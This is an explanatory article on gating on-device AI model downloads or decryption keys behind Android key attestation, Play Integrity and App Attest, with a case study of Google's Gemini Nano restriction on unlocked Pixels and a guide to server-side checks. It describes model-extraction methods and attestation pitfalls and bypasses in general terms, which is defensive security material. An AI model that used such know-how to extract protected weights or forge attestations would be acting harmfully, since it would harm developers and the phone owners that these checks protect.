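# Device and Key Attestation as a Gate on Downloading or Decrypting AI Models

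## What device attestation is and why models are put behind it

Device attestation lets a phone, tablet or computer give a remote server signed evidence about its own condition. The evidence, called an attestation, can cover the hardware that holds a cryptographic key, the operating system the device started, or the app making a request. The server checks the signature, compares the contents with its requirements and decides whether to go ahead. Banks, game companies and issuers of digital identity documents use attestation to keep altered apps and devices away from their services.

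Android offers device attestation in two forms. Key attestation comes from the phone's secure hardware, while the Play Integrity API is a Google service that returns an assessment of an app and the device it runs on. Apple's counterpart is App Attest. A developer can use any of them to restrict access to an AI model, so that the phone receives the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the developer's server has accepted the attestation evidence.

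### A model on someone else's phone

Running a model on a phone requires storing the model file there. Users get privacy, quick answers and offline use, but *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such models, points out that this also takes the file out of the developer's control. An attacker can install the app on their own phone and take it apart at leisure, without breaking into anyone else's device.

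If a model file is unencrypted, extracting it from an app is mostly a matter of searching. Model files have recognisable extensions such as ".tflite", and early extraction tools unpacked apps and looked for them. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes one project that searched more than 200,000 Android apps and obtained 16,500 models.

Encryption defeats that kind of search. But the phone must decrypt the model before running it, so the app needs the model key, the symmetric key with which the developer encrypted the file. A developer who puts the key inside the app gives it to everyone who installs the app. Google's *System and kernel security* warns that a key stored on the device gives no protection against someone with full control of the operating system, and suggests keeping the key elsewhere, such as on a server. AeroGear's *Android Security Guide* notes that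 this protection is temporary, because the app must eventually receive the key, and whoever controls the phone can then reach it too. Protecting an encrypted model therefore depends on controlling who gets the key, and on what sort of phone.

*Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of a Google component that runs a model on Android phones, explains that an attacker with privileged access to the phone can intercept the function that loads a model and copy the decrypted model. Most of the software that runs models is open source, so this function is fairly easy to find. DeMistify, an automated tool that combines analysis of an app's code with interception while the app runs, reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*.

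*THEMIS* (2025), however, tried a known method of extracting decrypted models from memory on several real apps, and it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some were extracted without the information needed to use them. In other cases, the developers had written their own decryption functions, and the tool looked in the wrong place. These failures are a serious obstacle for a tool meant to work on thousands of apps, but probably a smaller one for a person with time to work on a single valuable model.

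### The gate in five steps

The developer runs a release server, which checks attestations and decides whether to hand over the model or its key. The exchange goes like this:

1. The app asks the release server for the model.
2. The server replies with a challenge, a random value that it has not used before.
3. The phone produces an attestation tied to that challenge, and the app sends it to the server.
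4. The server checks that the signature is valid, that the challenge is the one it sent, and that the phone and app meet the developer's requirements.
5. If everything passes, the server sends the model or the model key. Otherwise it refuses, or offers something less valuable.

The challenge prevents replay. Without it, someone could record a valid attestation from a healthy phone and send it later from a different machine.

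Steps 3 and 4 differ between systems. With Android key attestation, the phone's secure hardware signs the evidence and the release server checks it itself. With Play Integrity, Google assesses the app and device and returns verdicts, such as MEETS_STRONG_INTEGRITY, for the developer's server to act on. With App Attest, Apple certifies a key on the device once, and the app uses that key to sign later requests. Apple calls these later signatures assertions. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* gives downloading premium content as an example of when to ask for one, and downloading a model is an obvious similar case.

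At step 5, the developer can require attestation for either the model or its decryption key. An encrypted model can't be used without its key, so the developer can put the multi-gigabyte file on an ordinary public download server and require attestation only for the key, which is a few bytes long.

### Signatures, certificates and the root

The model key both encrypts and decrypts, so everyone who needs to read the file must have it. Attestation relies on key pairs instead. The owner of a pair keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the owner computes a value, called a signature, from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. The scheme works only if nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

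A valid signature doesn't prove that the description is true. An attacker could make a fresh key pair, sign a false description of a phone, and send the server both the description and the public key. The server therefore needs a reason to trust the public key, which certificates provide. A certificate is a signed statement about a public key, such as who owns it or where its private half is stored. The signer's own key also has a certificate, signed by someone higher in the chain, and the chain ends at a root key that the server trusts because the developer put it there.

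In Android key attestation, the phone makes a new key pair, called the attested key. The secure hardware holds a different private key, the attestation key, which signs a certificate describing the attested key. Further certificates connect the attestation key to a root that belongs to Google, and the release server checks each certificate in the chain.

What a certificate chain proves depends on the root certificate at its end. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* explains that on phones without hardware attestation, mostly ones that launched with a version of Android older than 7.0, Android produces similar certificates in software. The key that signs them is in Android's public source code, so a chain signed with it proves nothing even if every signature is correct, because an attacker could have made it. If the root is Google's and Google has not revoked any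 certificate in the chain, the developer knows that the attested key is in hardware Google believes to be secure and has the properties listed in the certificate. Google makes no claim about the hardware for chains with any other root.

### Secure hardware

An attestation key is useful only while it stays secret, even from the phone's own operating system. Android phones commonly keep such keys in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the main processor that the hardware isolates from Android. Some also have a StrongBox, a key store on a separate, tamper-resistant secure processor with its own storage and random-number generator. Google's *Key and ID attestation* rates both as highly resistant to remote compromise. It rates the TEE as moderately resistant to direct hardware attacks and StrongBox as highly resistant to them.

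Apple's version is the Secure Enclave, a subsystem isolated from the main processor in every iPhone since the 5s. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the company designed it to keep sensitive data safe even if an attacker compromises the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Before key attestation, a server had no reliable way to find out whether a key was in secure hardware. Android's key store accepted whatever the software below it reported. Google introduced key attestation in Android 7.0 to fix this.

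The secure hardware prevents an app's keys from being copied off the phone. An attacker who has taken over Android may still be able to use the keys on that phone, according to Google's *Android Keystore system*. The model itself normally runs outside the secure hardware, in memory that a compromised operating system can read, so a gate has to check the operating system as well.

### Verified Boot, the bootloader lock and rooting

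A phone starts in stages, and under Verified Boot each stage checks the next before running it. On an iPhone, the first stage is the Boot ROM, code that Apple fixes in the chip during manufacture. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the Boot ROM contains Apple's root public key and uses it to check the signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then checks the kernel. If anyone but Apple changes the bootloader, the signature no longer matches and the phone will not run it.

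Android works similarly, except that on many phones the owner can turn the protection off by unlocking the bootloader. Google's *Device state* explains that a locked phone starts only a properly signed operating system, whereas an unlocked phone shows a warning and then starts whatever is installed. Developers and people who prefer a different version of Android have good reasons to unlock their phones. Locking or unlocking the bootloader erases the user's data.

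Some phones, including Google's Pixels, let the owner install their own signing key. Google's *boot flow* assigns a colour to each state: green for a locked phone that relies on the manufacturer's key, yellow for a locked phone that relies on the owner's key, and orange for an unlocked phone. On a yellow phone, the bootloader is locked and Verified Boot is working, but the owner has approved the software. A server that checked only whether the bootloader was locked would accept an operating system that the attacker had built.

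Rooting means gaining full control of a phone's operating system. It usually follows unlocking the bootloader, but Google notes that someone who exploits a kernel bug can get root access without unlocking the bootloader and erasing the phone's data. Verified Boot checks software at startup, so a phone that passes the check may still come under an attacker's control later.

Jailbreaking is the iPhone counterpart of rooting. Apple's *Unauthorized modification of iOS* describes it as modification that bypasses the phone's security features. iPhones have no unlock setting, so a jailbreak depends on finding a flaw.

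### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), a white paper for organisations that issue digital identity documents, distinguishes three things an issuer should look for in an attestation. All three apply directly to models.

- **This key lives in secure hardware.** If it does not, someone can copy the private key to another computer and answer the server's challenges from there.
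- **This device started approved software.** If it did not, someone with root access can let the genuine app fetch the model and then copy it out of memory.
- **This app is the genuine one.** If it is not, someone can write an app of their own, run it on a perfectly healthy phone, ask for the model key and save it.

If an attacker unlocks the bootloader of a recent phone and roots it, the TEE can still make a key and sign an accurate attestation. The attestation's boot-state fields will show that the phone is unlocked, but its signatures are valid and the root is Google's. A server that doesn't check the boot-state fields will correctly determine that the key is in secure hardware, then release the model to a phone the developer wanted to exclude.

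The three systems do not cover the same claims:

| Claim | Android key attestation | Play Integrity | App Attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key lives in secure hardware | Yes; the certificate gives the level: software, TEE or StrongBox | No; the verdicts concern the app and device, not a key of the app's | Yes; Apple certifies a key that the device makes and keeps in its Secure Enclave |
| The device started approved software | Yes; the certificate gives the bootloader lock and Verified Boot state | Yes, as a Google verdict; the strength of the evidence depends on the label and Android version | Not reliably |
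| The app is the genuine one | Yes, but only if the operating system is sound | Yes; Google compares the app with the version it knows from Google Play | Yes; this is its main purpose |

The condition in the lower left cell exists because Android's secure hardware relies on the operating system to identify the app requesting a key. Google says the link between key and app is therefore "only as secure as the operating system itself". A server should check that the device is running approved software before it accepts the app's name.

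Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes a combined check that requests come from a genuine app, installed by Google Play, on a genuine and certified Android device. This is convenient, but it makes the gate depend on Google's services. In its guidance for digital identity wallets, the German interior ministry (BMI) notes that key attestation can also provide hardware-backed proof of boot integrity, and could do so on versions of Android without Google Play services.

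App Attest, by contrast, focuses more on the app than on the device. Apple presents it as a defence against modified apps distributed outside the App Store, and Apple's *DeviceCheck* states that it "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system". Apple also hasn't made public how it recognises a modified app. When a developer asked about this on Apple's forum, in *How does Apple certify the keys and queries of an application*, the Apple engineer who replied did not know and could find nothing about App Attest in the company's security guide. Developers who rely on App Attest must therefore trust Apple's judgement without being able to examine its method.

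### Why the check has to run on a server

Google cautions against validating a certificate chain on the device that produced it, because a compromised Android system could make the check accept something untrustworthy. Letting the app examine the phone and refuse to load the model if something looked wrong would be simpler, but it carries this risk.

The attacker can edit the app so that it skips the check, or alter the operating system so that the function the app calls always returns "genuine". Sound certificates and well-written checking code don't help when the attacker controls what the code does. DeMistify's scripts already interfere with running apps in this way, which helps them get past restrictions such as licence checks. By the time a local check runs, the model and its key are already on the phone, so the check can't withhold them and the attacker only has to get around a refusal.

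If the release server does the check instead, the model key stays on the server until the evidence has passed, and the checking code runs on a machine the attacker does not control. The attacker can still send the server anything, but altering a genuine attestation invalidates its signature, and writing a new one requires an attestation key whose certificate chains to a root the server trusts. The attacker therefore needs a leaked attestation key, a healthy phone whose evidence can be passed off as coming from another device, or a flaw that lets a compromised phone produce evidence of good health.

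## Deciding what the gate has to stop

A release server can detect that a phone's bootloader is unlocked, but not whether the owner is a thief or a hobbyist. So before choosing which phones to refuse, a developer needs some idea of who will try to get past the gate, what they want, and how much trouble a refusal would cause them.

### Who tries to get past it

Casual copiers want a free model and will spend an evening trying to get one. A gate stops nearly all of them, because the app package no longer contains a usable model and getting the key takes more skill or patience than they have. But a gate can't stop them from downloading a copy that someone else has extracted and posted online.

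Most owners who root their phones aren't trying to get the model. *Google seems to disable some AI features on Pixel 9* (Schoon, 2024) lists the usual reasons for unlocking a bootloader, which are trying out new software releases, installing a different version of Android, or making deeper changes to the system. These owners want the AI features to work as they do on any other phone. The gate harms them more than anyone else, since they lose features on a phone they paid for and can only get them back by relocking the bootloader, which erases the phone. Some will look for a way to make the phone appear locked. They tend to publish what they find, and then people with worse intentions can use it too.

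A model thief wants the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The thief may be a competitor with the budget and staff to buy one phone of every type, keep the ones with exploitable flaws and discard any that the server blocks. A few dozen phones cost little compared with training a valuable model. The gate still makes theft harder, because rooting any cheap phone is no longer enough. The thief would need a leaked attestation key or a way to take over a phone that still passes the checks, and finding either could take weeks of skilled work.

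Thieves can be far better equipped than that. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* introduces a report, written with the research organisation RAND, that ranks attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations and identifies 38 ways to attack weights. Phone attestation defends against the lower part of that range, so a company that has to keep a model from a foreign intelligence service shouldn't put it on phones.

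Malware gives an attacker control of someone else's phone. It usually targets the owner's money, messages or passwords, which a gate on a model doesn't protect. An attacker who wants the model could get it more directly by buying a phone that comes with it. Infecting a phone is still attractive because the phone booted in a healthy state, so its attestations can continue to pass after the malware takes control. The attacker may also use the phone to produce attestations for another device, which is a form of relay.

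### One success is enough

Most companies use attestation to control fraud, and fraud losses grow with the number of bad devices that get in. Suppose 1,000 rogue phones would each cost a shop $100 a year in fake accounts and abused discounts. A gate that blocks 99% of them lets in ten and cuts the annual loss from $100,000 to $1,000, which most shops would be very happy with.

If the same gate protects a model and 1,000 people try to extract it, ten get through. Each of them has the same weights as every paying customer, and any one of them can post the file for the other 990, so the developer is hardly better off than with no gate.

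*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, written at Microsoft when Napster was recent news, argues that any protection system will leak popular music, films and software. It assumes that some users will always manage to get a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link them together. The argument covers works distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and the paper treats military and industrial secrets as a separate problem. A model on five million phones is distributed much more like a hit song than like an industrial secret, even if its developer thinks of it as a secret.

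Biddle and colleagues also asked whether an attack on one copy of a protection system can be repeated on all the others, a weakness they called "break-once, break everywhere". A system that resists such attacks is clearly better for a company selling many different films to many customers. It helps a model developer much less, because if every phone holds the same model, a thief who has broken one phone has no reason to break another.

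The size of the problem is easy to work out. Suppose that 5 million phones carry the model, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being a phone from which someone extracts it. If the phones are independent of one another, the chance that a whole year passes without a theft is

(1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000 ≈ e^−5 ≈ 0.7%

so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − e^−5, or about 99%. In general, for N phones with a chance p each, it is roughly 1 − e^−Np. The product Np is the expected number of thefts, here five a year. The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and a real developer would have to guess it. But the result stays uncomfortable over a wide range of guesses:

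| Yearly chance per phone | Expected thefts per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.5% |

A gate that makes extraction ten times less likely on every phone still leaves the developer with a 39% chance of losing the model within the year, though the same reduction would be an excellent result in fraud control. The risk is higher for larger fleets. *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Nano model is on more than 140 million devices. With that many, even a one-in-100-million annual chance of extraction per device gives 1.4 expected thefts a year and a 75% chance of at least one.

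Making extraction ten times harder does not make the model safe, but it can delay the first theft considerably. When the expected rate falls from five thefts a year to one every two years, the average wait for the first theft rises from about ten weeks to two years.

### When the argument is weaker

The calculation assumes that each phone's risk is independent, but a flaw in one type of phone affects every phone of that type, and a published tool may work on all of them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the only way to extract the model is a single flaw shared by all 5 million phones, that the chance of anyone finding it this year is one in a million, and that whoever finds it uses it on every phone. Each phone's risk is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one theft falls from 99% to one in a million. Shared flaws cause thefts to cluster, so a developer may see none for a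 long time and then many at once. Real fleets fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared risk. The 99% figure is therefore too high for phones that share most of their weaknesses, but the general point still holds because a large fleet also contains many types of phone, each with its own flaws.

It is probably better to count likely thieves than phones, because a model can be stolen even when almost nobody tries. If five owners out of 5 million are certain to succeed and the rest never attempt it, the average risk per owner is one in a million, but theft is certain. Theft is less likely when there are few capable thieves, or when they don't care enough to persist. Ten capable people with an even chance each give a 99.9% chance of at least one theft, whereas two people with a one-in-ten chance each give 19%.

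How many people try to steal a model will depend on what they could get legally. According to McCullough, Google built the latest Gemini Nano on Gemma 4, which it also publishes under an open licence. Anyone who just wants a good small model can download Gemma 4, and would gain only Google's later adjustments by extracting Gemini Nano. A model that does something unusual and has no free substitute is more tempting to steal.

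Replacing the model quickly also helps if the old one loses its value. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) describes the new model as up to four times faster than previous versions while using up to 60% less battery, so a thief holding last year's weights has an inferior product. But old models stay in use after new ones are released. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* lists three generations of Gemini Nano in use in November 2026. The newest runs on seven phones from Google and Samsung, while the oldest still runs on more than twenty phones and tablets from other makers. Developers also have to replace models faster than thieves steal them. At five expected thefts a year, a model replaced every three months still has a 71% chance of being stolen before its replacement arrives.

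The law deters some thieves, chiefly those with a business to lose. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports on a dispute over a model that turns selfies into animated characters. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained the model on artists' drawings. Yiruike, which operates the B612 camera app, later launched a similar effect, and Douyin sued. The court found the two models nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, the parts that pick out patterns in an image. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. On 31 March 2025, the court upheld a ruling against Yiruike under China's unfair-competition law, but did not accept that copyright protected the model.

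A lawsuit like that requires a defendant who ships the stolen model in a product that the owner can obtain and compare with the original. It would do little against an anonymous person who uploads the file and disappears. Biddle and colleagues observed a similar difference in file sharing. Companies mostly try to stay within the law, and legal action had been effective against central servers, but small groups of friends swapping files were much harder to reach. The paper also points out that slow copying protects the owner. If people can share only within small, isolated groups, even weak protection works well because leaked copies don't spread beyond the group.

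All this suggests giving the gate a modest goal, such as stopping casual copiers and delaying serious thieves until the next model is out. A developer who must prevent every theft won't manage it by tightening the list of acceptable phones. Each tightening also shuts out more honest owners, as Google's customers found in 2024.

### The gate on Gemini Nano

Gemini Nano, Google's small language model for phones, is the best-known model behind this kind of gate. An Android system service called AICore stores the model, updates it, and runs it for apps, so apps don't carry their own copies.

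AICore has no direct access to the internet. Google routes all of AICore's requests, including model downloads, through a separate open-source app called Private Compute Services. The separation and the public code are meant to protect privacy, because AICore handles sensitive text. Since every download of the model to a phone passes through this one app, it is a convenient place for a check.

Google released the Pixel 9 in August 2024 with several new features that depend on AICore. On 27 August, Android Authority's *PSA* (2024) collected complaints from XDA, a forum for people who modify their phones, that owners who had unlocked their bootloaders were losing Call Notes, Pixel Screenshots, Pixel Studio and the AI-written weather reports. The problem affected both the Pixel 8 and the Pixel 9. Schoon reported the same day that Pixel Screenshots could not download its models even on a phone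 that was unlocked but not rooted, and that relocking the bootloader fixed the problem. Unlike Android Authority, Schoon found that Pixel Studio still worked on unlocked phones, at least until the owner made further changes.

Nobody outside Google knew the cause yet. Forum users suspected a failed integrity check on Google's servers, and both outlets reported this as a likely explanation. According to Keverenge, writing for the technology site PiunikaWeb, the Android specialist Mishaal Rahman soon traced the problem to Private Compute Services, which had recently added key attestation to its download process.

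That explanation fits the symptoms well. A-SIT Plus' *Data Protection and Privacy in Mobile Attestation* lists the bootloader lock among the fields in an Android attestation, so a server that requires a locked bootloader would refuse an unlocked phone even if nobody had rooted it, and accept it again after relocking. But the explanation comes from Rahman, and Google's pages for app developers don't mention attestation when they describe the restriction.

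A workaround existed by 3 September, a week after the first press reports. Keverenge described a combination of community tools that made Private Compute Services treat an unlocked phone as locked, after which AICore could fetch the model and the missing features came back. The method relied on a forged attestation, which a later section explains. Keverenge warned that it might not work for everyone and that Google could block it. The people trying to get past this gate mostly wanted Call Notes and a screenshot organiser, and that was enough motive to defeat it within days.

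### What Google has confirmed

More than a year passed before the restriction was noticed in Google's documentation. On 8 October 2025, Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2025) reported that the page for ML Kit's summarisation feature, which lets apps shorten text with Gemini Nano, now explained the error FEATURE_NOT_FOUND. An app gets this error if the phone's bootloader is unlocked.

The restriction was still in place in 2026. Google's *Get started with Prompt API*, which covers sending free-form requests to Gemini Nano, states that "this API does not support devices with unlocked bootloaders." The Japanese edition of Google's *GenAI Summarization API* carries the same warning. An app gets the same error on an unlocked phone as it does when AICore hasn't finished downloading its settings. Google recommends waiting or restarting the phone in the second case, but neither will help if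 the bootloader is unlocked.

Neither page gives a reason. Android Authority and Android Central (*Pixel 9 owners might not want to unlock the bootloader*) both asked Google for one in August 2024, but Google doesn't seem to have answered publicly. Reporters have guessed at the reason. Android Authority wrote in 2025 that phone makers "presumably" do this to hamper debugging and limit what an adversary can learn about their software. *Unlocking Your Phone's Bootloader Will Disable Many Gemini AI Features, Confirms Google*, from Beebom Gadgets, presented a similar motive, protecting the model's integrity and security, as Google's actual aim. It may be right, but Google could equally have been thinking about the safety filters built into AICore or the cost of supporting modified phones. The record shows that Google excludes unlocked phones, but not whether it does so to prevent theft.

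### Getting the features back is not stealing the weights

Reports of the September 2024 workaround describe owners who regained Pixel Screenshots and Call Notes. None describes anyone copying usable weights off a Pixel, so the reports don't show that people broke Google's gate and took the model.

The workaround did matter for theft, because it put the model on phones whose owners could have root access, which a gate on a model is meant to prevent. A thief would still have had to find the model in storage or memory and recover it in a form that runs elsewhere, which is a separate and sometimes difficult task.

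People could get a version of Gemini Nano without a Pixel or a forged attestation by copying the weights from a computer's disk. Google has offered the model in its Chrome browser since 2024, according to a company statement in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), and Chrome stores it on desktop computers as a file called weights.bin. Around June 2024, wave-on-discord posted a 1.78-gigabyte file of that name in *gemini-nano* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Another page there is titled *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*; Canary is the experimental edition of Chrome.

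These uploads show how little a gate on phones achieves if the same model is available somewhere less protected. The desktop and phone versions may well have differed, so the uploads aren't proof that the Pixel 9's own model leaked. Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* describes Gemini Nano running on laptops and watches too. In the earlier calculation, N has to include every device that receives the model, and those outside the gate may have a much larger p.

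### Protected Download checks the file, not the phone

Google's *Private Compute Services* (2021) lists another safeguard for model downloads, Protected Download, which uses a transparency log to verify that a downloaded file is an official Google file. Its name makes it easy to mistake for the gate.

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove or change them without being detected. For each official file, Google can record a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. The phone computes the hash of the file it received and checks whether that hash is in the log. Google's *Binary Transparency* explains that this kind of check is useful even against an attacker who has obtained Google's software-signing keys. The attacker could put a valid signature on a doctored file, but a phone that accepts only logged files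 would reject it. To get the file accepted, the attacker would have to add it to the public log, where somebody is more likely to notice it, as Google says of its log for apps.

Protected Download helps the phone decide whether to trust the file, while attestation works in the other direction and helps Google's server decide whether to trust the phone. Checking the file protects the phone's owner from a tampered model, which is a real danger if malware or a compromised download server is involved. It does not stop a thief, because a thief wants the official file, which passes verification.

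### Few public examples

Gemini Nano is the only deployed case of a gate like this with a substantial public record, and much of that record comes from forum users and reporters. Companies have published very little about such gates on other AI models, though some may well use them and prefer not to discuss it.

The practice is older than on-device AI. According to Android Authority, about a decade earlier Sony disabled some of the camera's image processing on Xperia phones with unlocked bootloaders. Those owners lost picture quality, much as Pixel owners later lost Call Notes. Neither episode provides an estimate of how many thefts a gate has prevented or delayed, which would be most useful to a developer here.

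## Checking an Android key attestation

Google's gate on Gemini Nano appears to rely on Android key attestation. Other developers can build the same kind of gate, because Google publishes the format of the evidence, the root certificates and a library that does much of the checking. Developers still have to make sure that every check runs and decide which phones to accept.

### What the phone sends

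The release server generates a random challenge, stores it and sends it to the app. The app requests a new key pair from Android and includes the challenge in the request. Android passes the request to KeyMint (Keymaster before Android 12), the component in secure hardware that makes, uses and attests keys. KeyMint makes the pair, writes a certificate describing it, and signs the certificate with the phone's attestation key. Android's compatibility rules, reproduced in Unplugged's *Keys and Credentials*, require the secure hardware to protect the attestation key and do the signing, so a compromised copy of Android can request an attestation but can't sign one.

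The app receives a chain of certificates and forwards it to the server. The first certificate, called the leaf, describes the attested key, and the last is the root.

The leaf has the same format as a website's certificate, but the fields that normally identify the owner are useless here. On every phone, the leaf's serial number is 1 and its subject is "Android Keystore Key". Le Guevel (2026) calls this a common trap in *Bypassing Android Hardware Attestation from the Analyst's Chair*. The information about the phone is in the attestation extension, a block of structured data inside the certificate.

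### Checking the chain before reading it

The server checks the certificates first, because the extension can't be trusted until its signer is verified. It checks each certificate's signature against the public key in the next certificate, and checks that the root's public key is one of Google's. It then checks whether any of the certificates are on the status list, where Google publishes revoked and suspended attestation certificates. Every leaf has the serial number 1, so listing is only useful for the certificates above it.

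Phones that use Remote Key Provisioning (RKP), Google's system for issuing attestation certificates over the network, get short-lived certificates. Google currently replaces them every 14 days, so the server should not ignore an expired one. The leaf's validity dates are less reliable. If the app doesn't set a start date, KeyMint uses the time at which the key was created, and a phone whose clock runs five minutes fast will produce a leaf that isn't valid yet by the server's clock. A-SIT Plus' *Android Attestation Deep Dive* recommends enforcing the dates on the certificates above the leaf, and tolerating odd dates in the leaf only if the server has a strict time limit of its own. The server can set that limit by refusing answers that arrive more than a few minutes after it issued the challenge.

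The server must also read the extension from the right certificate. Suppose an attacker has an uncompromised phone and wants to pass off a key on a laptop as a hardware key. The phone makes a key and returns a genuine chain for it. The attacker then writes another certificate, which describes the laptop's key as if it were in secure hardware, signs it with the phone's new key, and adds it to the end of the chain. Every signature is correct and the root is Google's, so a server that reads the extension in the leaf will accept the attacker's description.

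Google therefore tells developers to start from the root and trust only the first attestation extension, because secure hardware did not issue any that appear later in the chain. Some newer chains also have a provisioning information extension, and in those the attestation extension must be in the next certificate. A release server doesn't need chains with extra certificates at the end, so it can reject them. A-SIT Plus also recommends checking each certificate's basic constraints, which show whether its key may sign other certificates. This check should catch the same trick if the phone's new key has no such permission.

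### Inside the attestation extension

Google defines eight top-level fields:

| Field | Contents | What the release server does |
|---|---|---|
| attestationVersion | Version of the format: 1 to 4 for Keymaster, 100 to 500 for KeyMint | Chooses the matching parser |
| attestationSecurityLevel | Software, TrustedEnvironment or StrongBox, for the place where the attested key is stored | Rejects Software |
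| keyMintVersion | Version of KeyMint or Keymaster | Records it |
| keyMintSecurityLevel | The same three levels, for KeyMint itself | Rejects Software |
| attestationChallenge | The challenge that the app passed in | Compares it with the one issued, then never accepts it again |
| uniqueId | A device identifier that changes every 30 days; empty unless a system app asked for it | Ignores it |
| softwareEnforced | Properties that Android supplied | Uses them only if the boot state is good |
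| hardwareEnforced | Properties that the secure hardware supplied | Reads the boot state here |

The server needs to check both security levels. According to an older edition of Google's reference page, Android can produce a software attestation for a key that is stored in hardware. The key may be safe, but a compromised Android system could have falsified the attestation.

The last two fields are lists, and the same entries can appear in either. Entries in hardwareEnforced come from the TEE or StrongBox, and Android has no control over them. Android's code supplies the entries in softwareEnforced, so anyone with root access can change them before the secure hardware signs the certificate. The signature is still valid when those entries are false. A server that looks for the boot state in both lists and takes whichever it finds could accept the attacker's version.

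Every entry in both lists is optional, so the server should treat a missing boot state as a failure. A missing state is easy to misread as Verified, the best state, because the format represents Verified as 0 and many programming languages give unset numbers the value 0.

The lists can also include the phone's brand and model if the app asks for them. The secure hardware compares the names in the request with copies that the manufacturer stored at the factory, and the attestation fails if any name doesn't match. This helps a developer whose AI model is meant for only a few types of phone.

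### The boot state

The boot state is in a hardwareEnforced entry called rootOfTrust, which has four fields:

- **deviceLocked** is true if the bootloader is locked.
- **verifiedBootState** is the result of Verified Boot.
- **verifiedBootKey** is a hash of the public key that Verified Boot relied on.
- **verifiedBootHash** is a hash of everything that Verified Boot protects, so it changes with each version of the operating system.

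The second of these has four possible values, which correspond to the colours that the bootloader uses:

| verifiedBootState | Colour | Meaning | verifiedBootKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Green | The software passed the check against the manufacturer's key | Hash of the manufacturer's key |
| SelfSigned | Yellow | The software passed the check against a key that the owner installed | Hash of the owner's key |
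| Unverified | Orange | The bootloader is unlocked, so the owner can change anything | 32 zero bytes |
| Failed | Red | The software failed the check | Not reliable |

A release server will normally require deviceLocked to be true and verifiedBootState to be Verified. It should never receive an attestation with the value Failed, because the bootloader stops in that state and Android never starts, but it should still reject one if it does.

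Checking the other two fields is optional. A server can keep a list of acceptable boot keys to admit phones running particular alternative operating systems, which report SelfSigned. Checking verifiedBootHash would be stricter, but the developer would need a list of every approved system version for every type of phone. Keeping that list up to date would be a lot of work for a model that runs on phones from many manufacturers.

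The boot state describes the phone when it made the key. If someone later exploits a flaw in Android, the old attestation still looks valid. Unlocking the bootloader, however, makes the phone's existing keys unusable, according to A-SIT Plus. So if an app can still sign with a key attested last month, nobody has unlocked the phone's bootloader since, although somebody may have rooted the phone another way. Asking for a fresh attestation before releasing each new model is a sensible precaution.

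### Patch level and key properties

A thief can use a published flaw to take control of a phone with old software without unlocking its bootloader. The attestation helps identify such phones because it includes the date of the last security update. The main entry, osPatchLevel, gives the year and month as a six-digit number, such as 201808 for August 2018. Two other entries, vendorPatchLevel and bootPatchLevel, cover the manufacturer's software and the kernel, but Google recommends osPatchLevel for judging whether a phone is up to date.

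Choosing the minimum patch level is harder than checking it. A server that requires an update from the past three months will exclude many phones with flaws that make them easy to root, but it will also exclude every honest owner whose manufacturer is slow with updates or has stopped making them. A recent patch doesn't make up for a bad boot state, because someone who has a phone with an unlocked bootloader can install the latest version of Android and then root it.

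The server also checks where the key came from and what it can do. WebAuthn, a web standard for logging in with keys instead of passwords, requires two values, as Lundberg (2026) notes in a change to its specification. The key's origin must be "generated", which means that the secure hardware made it, because an imported key could also exist on another computer. The key's purpose must be "sign". These values also suit a release server that will have the phone sign later requests, but a server that encrypts the model key to the attested key needs a different purpose.

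### The app's name and signature

The attestationApplicationId entry contains the app's package name, such as com.example.notes, its version number, and a digest (a hash) of the developer's signing certificate. The server needs to check both the name and the digest. Anyone can build an app called com.example.notes and install it on an uncompromised phone, but its signing certificate will be different unless they have stolen the developer's signing key.

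The app's identity in the attestation comes from Android, not from the secure hardware, so an attacker on a rooted phone can supply the genuine app's details and KeyMint will sign them. The server should ignore the app's identity if the boot state is bad.

Developers also need to keep the list of digests current. Google's *Security for the Quantum Era* announces that Google Play will start prompting developers to upgrade their signing keys at least every two years. If a developer upgrades a key without adding the new digest to the server's list, the gate will refuse the genuine app on every phone that has the update. The server can also use the version number to withhold the model key from old versions of the app with known flaws.

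### One phone accepted, one refused

The table shows two phones being checked at the same gate. The developer accepts either kind of secure hardware and requires a security update from July 2026 or later. Phone B's boot state and security level come from a test in which Le Guevel sent an attestation from a rooted phone to a demonstration server. The other values are made up, and the long ones are shortened.

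| Check | Requirement | Phone A | Phone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and dates | All valid | Valid | Valid |
| Root | One of Google's | ECDSA P-384 root | ECDSA P-384 root |
| Status list | No certificate listed | None listed | None listed |
| attestationChallenge | The one sent to this phone | 9c41…e7b0, matches | b25e…08d4, matches |
| Both security levels | TrustedEnvironment or StrongBox | TrustedEnvironment | StrongBox |
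| deviceLocked | true | true | **false** |
| verifiedBootState | Verified | Verified | **Unverified** |
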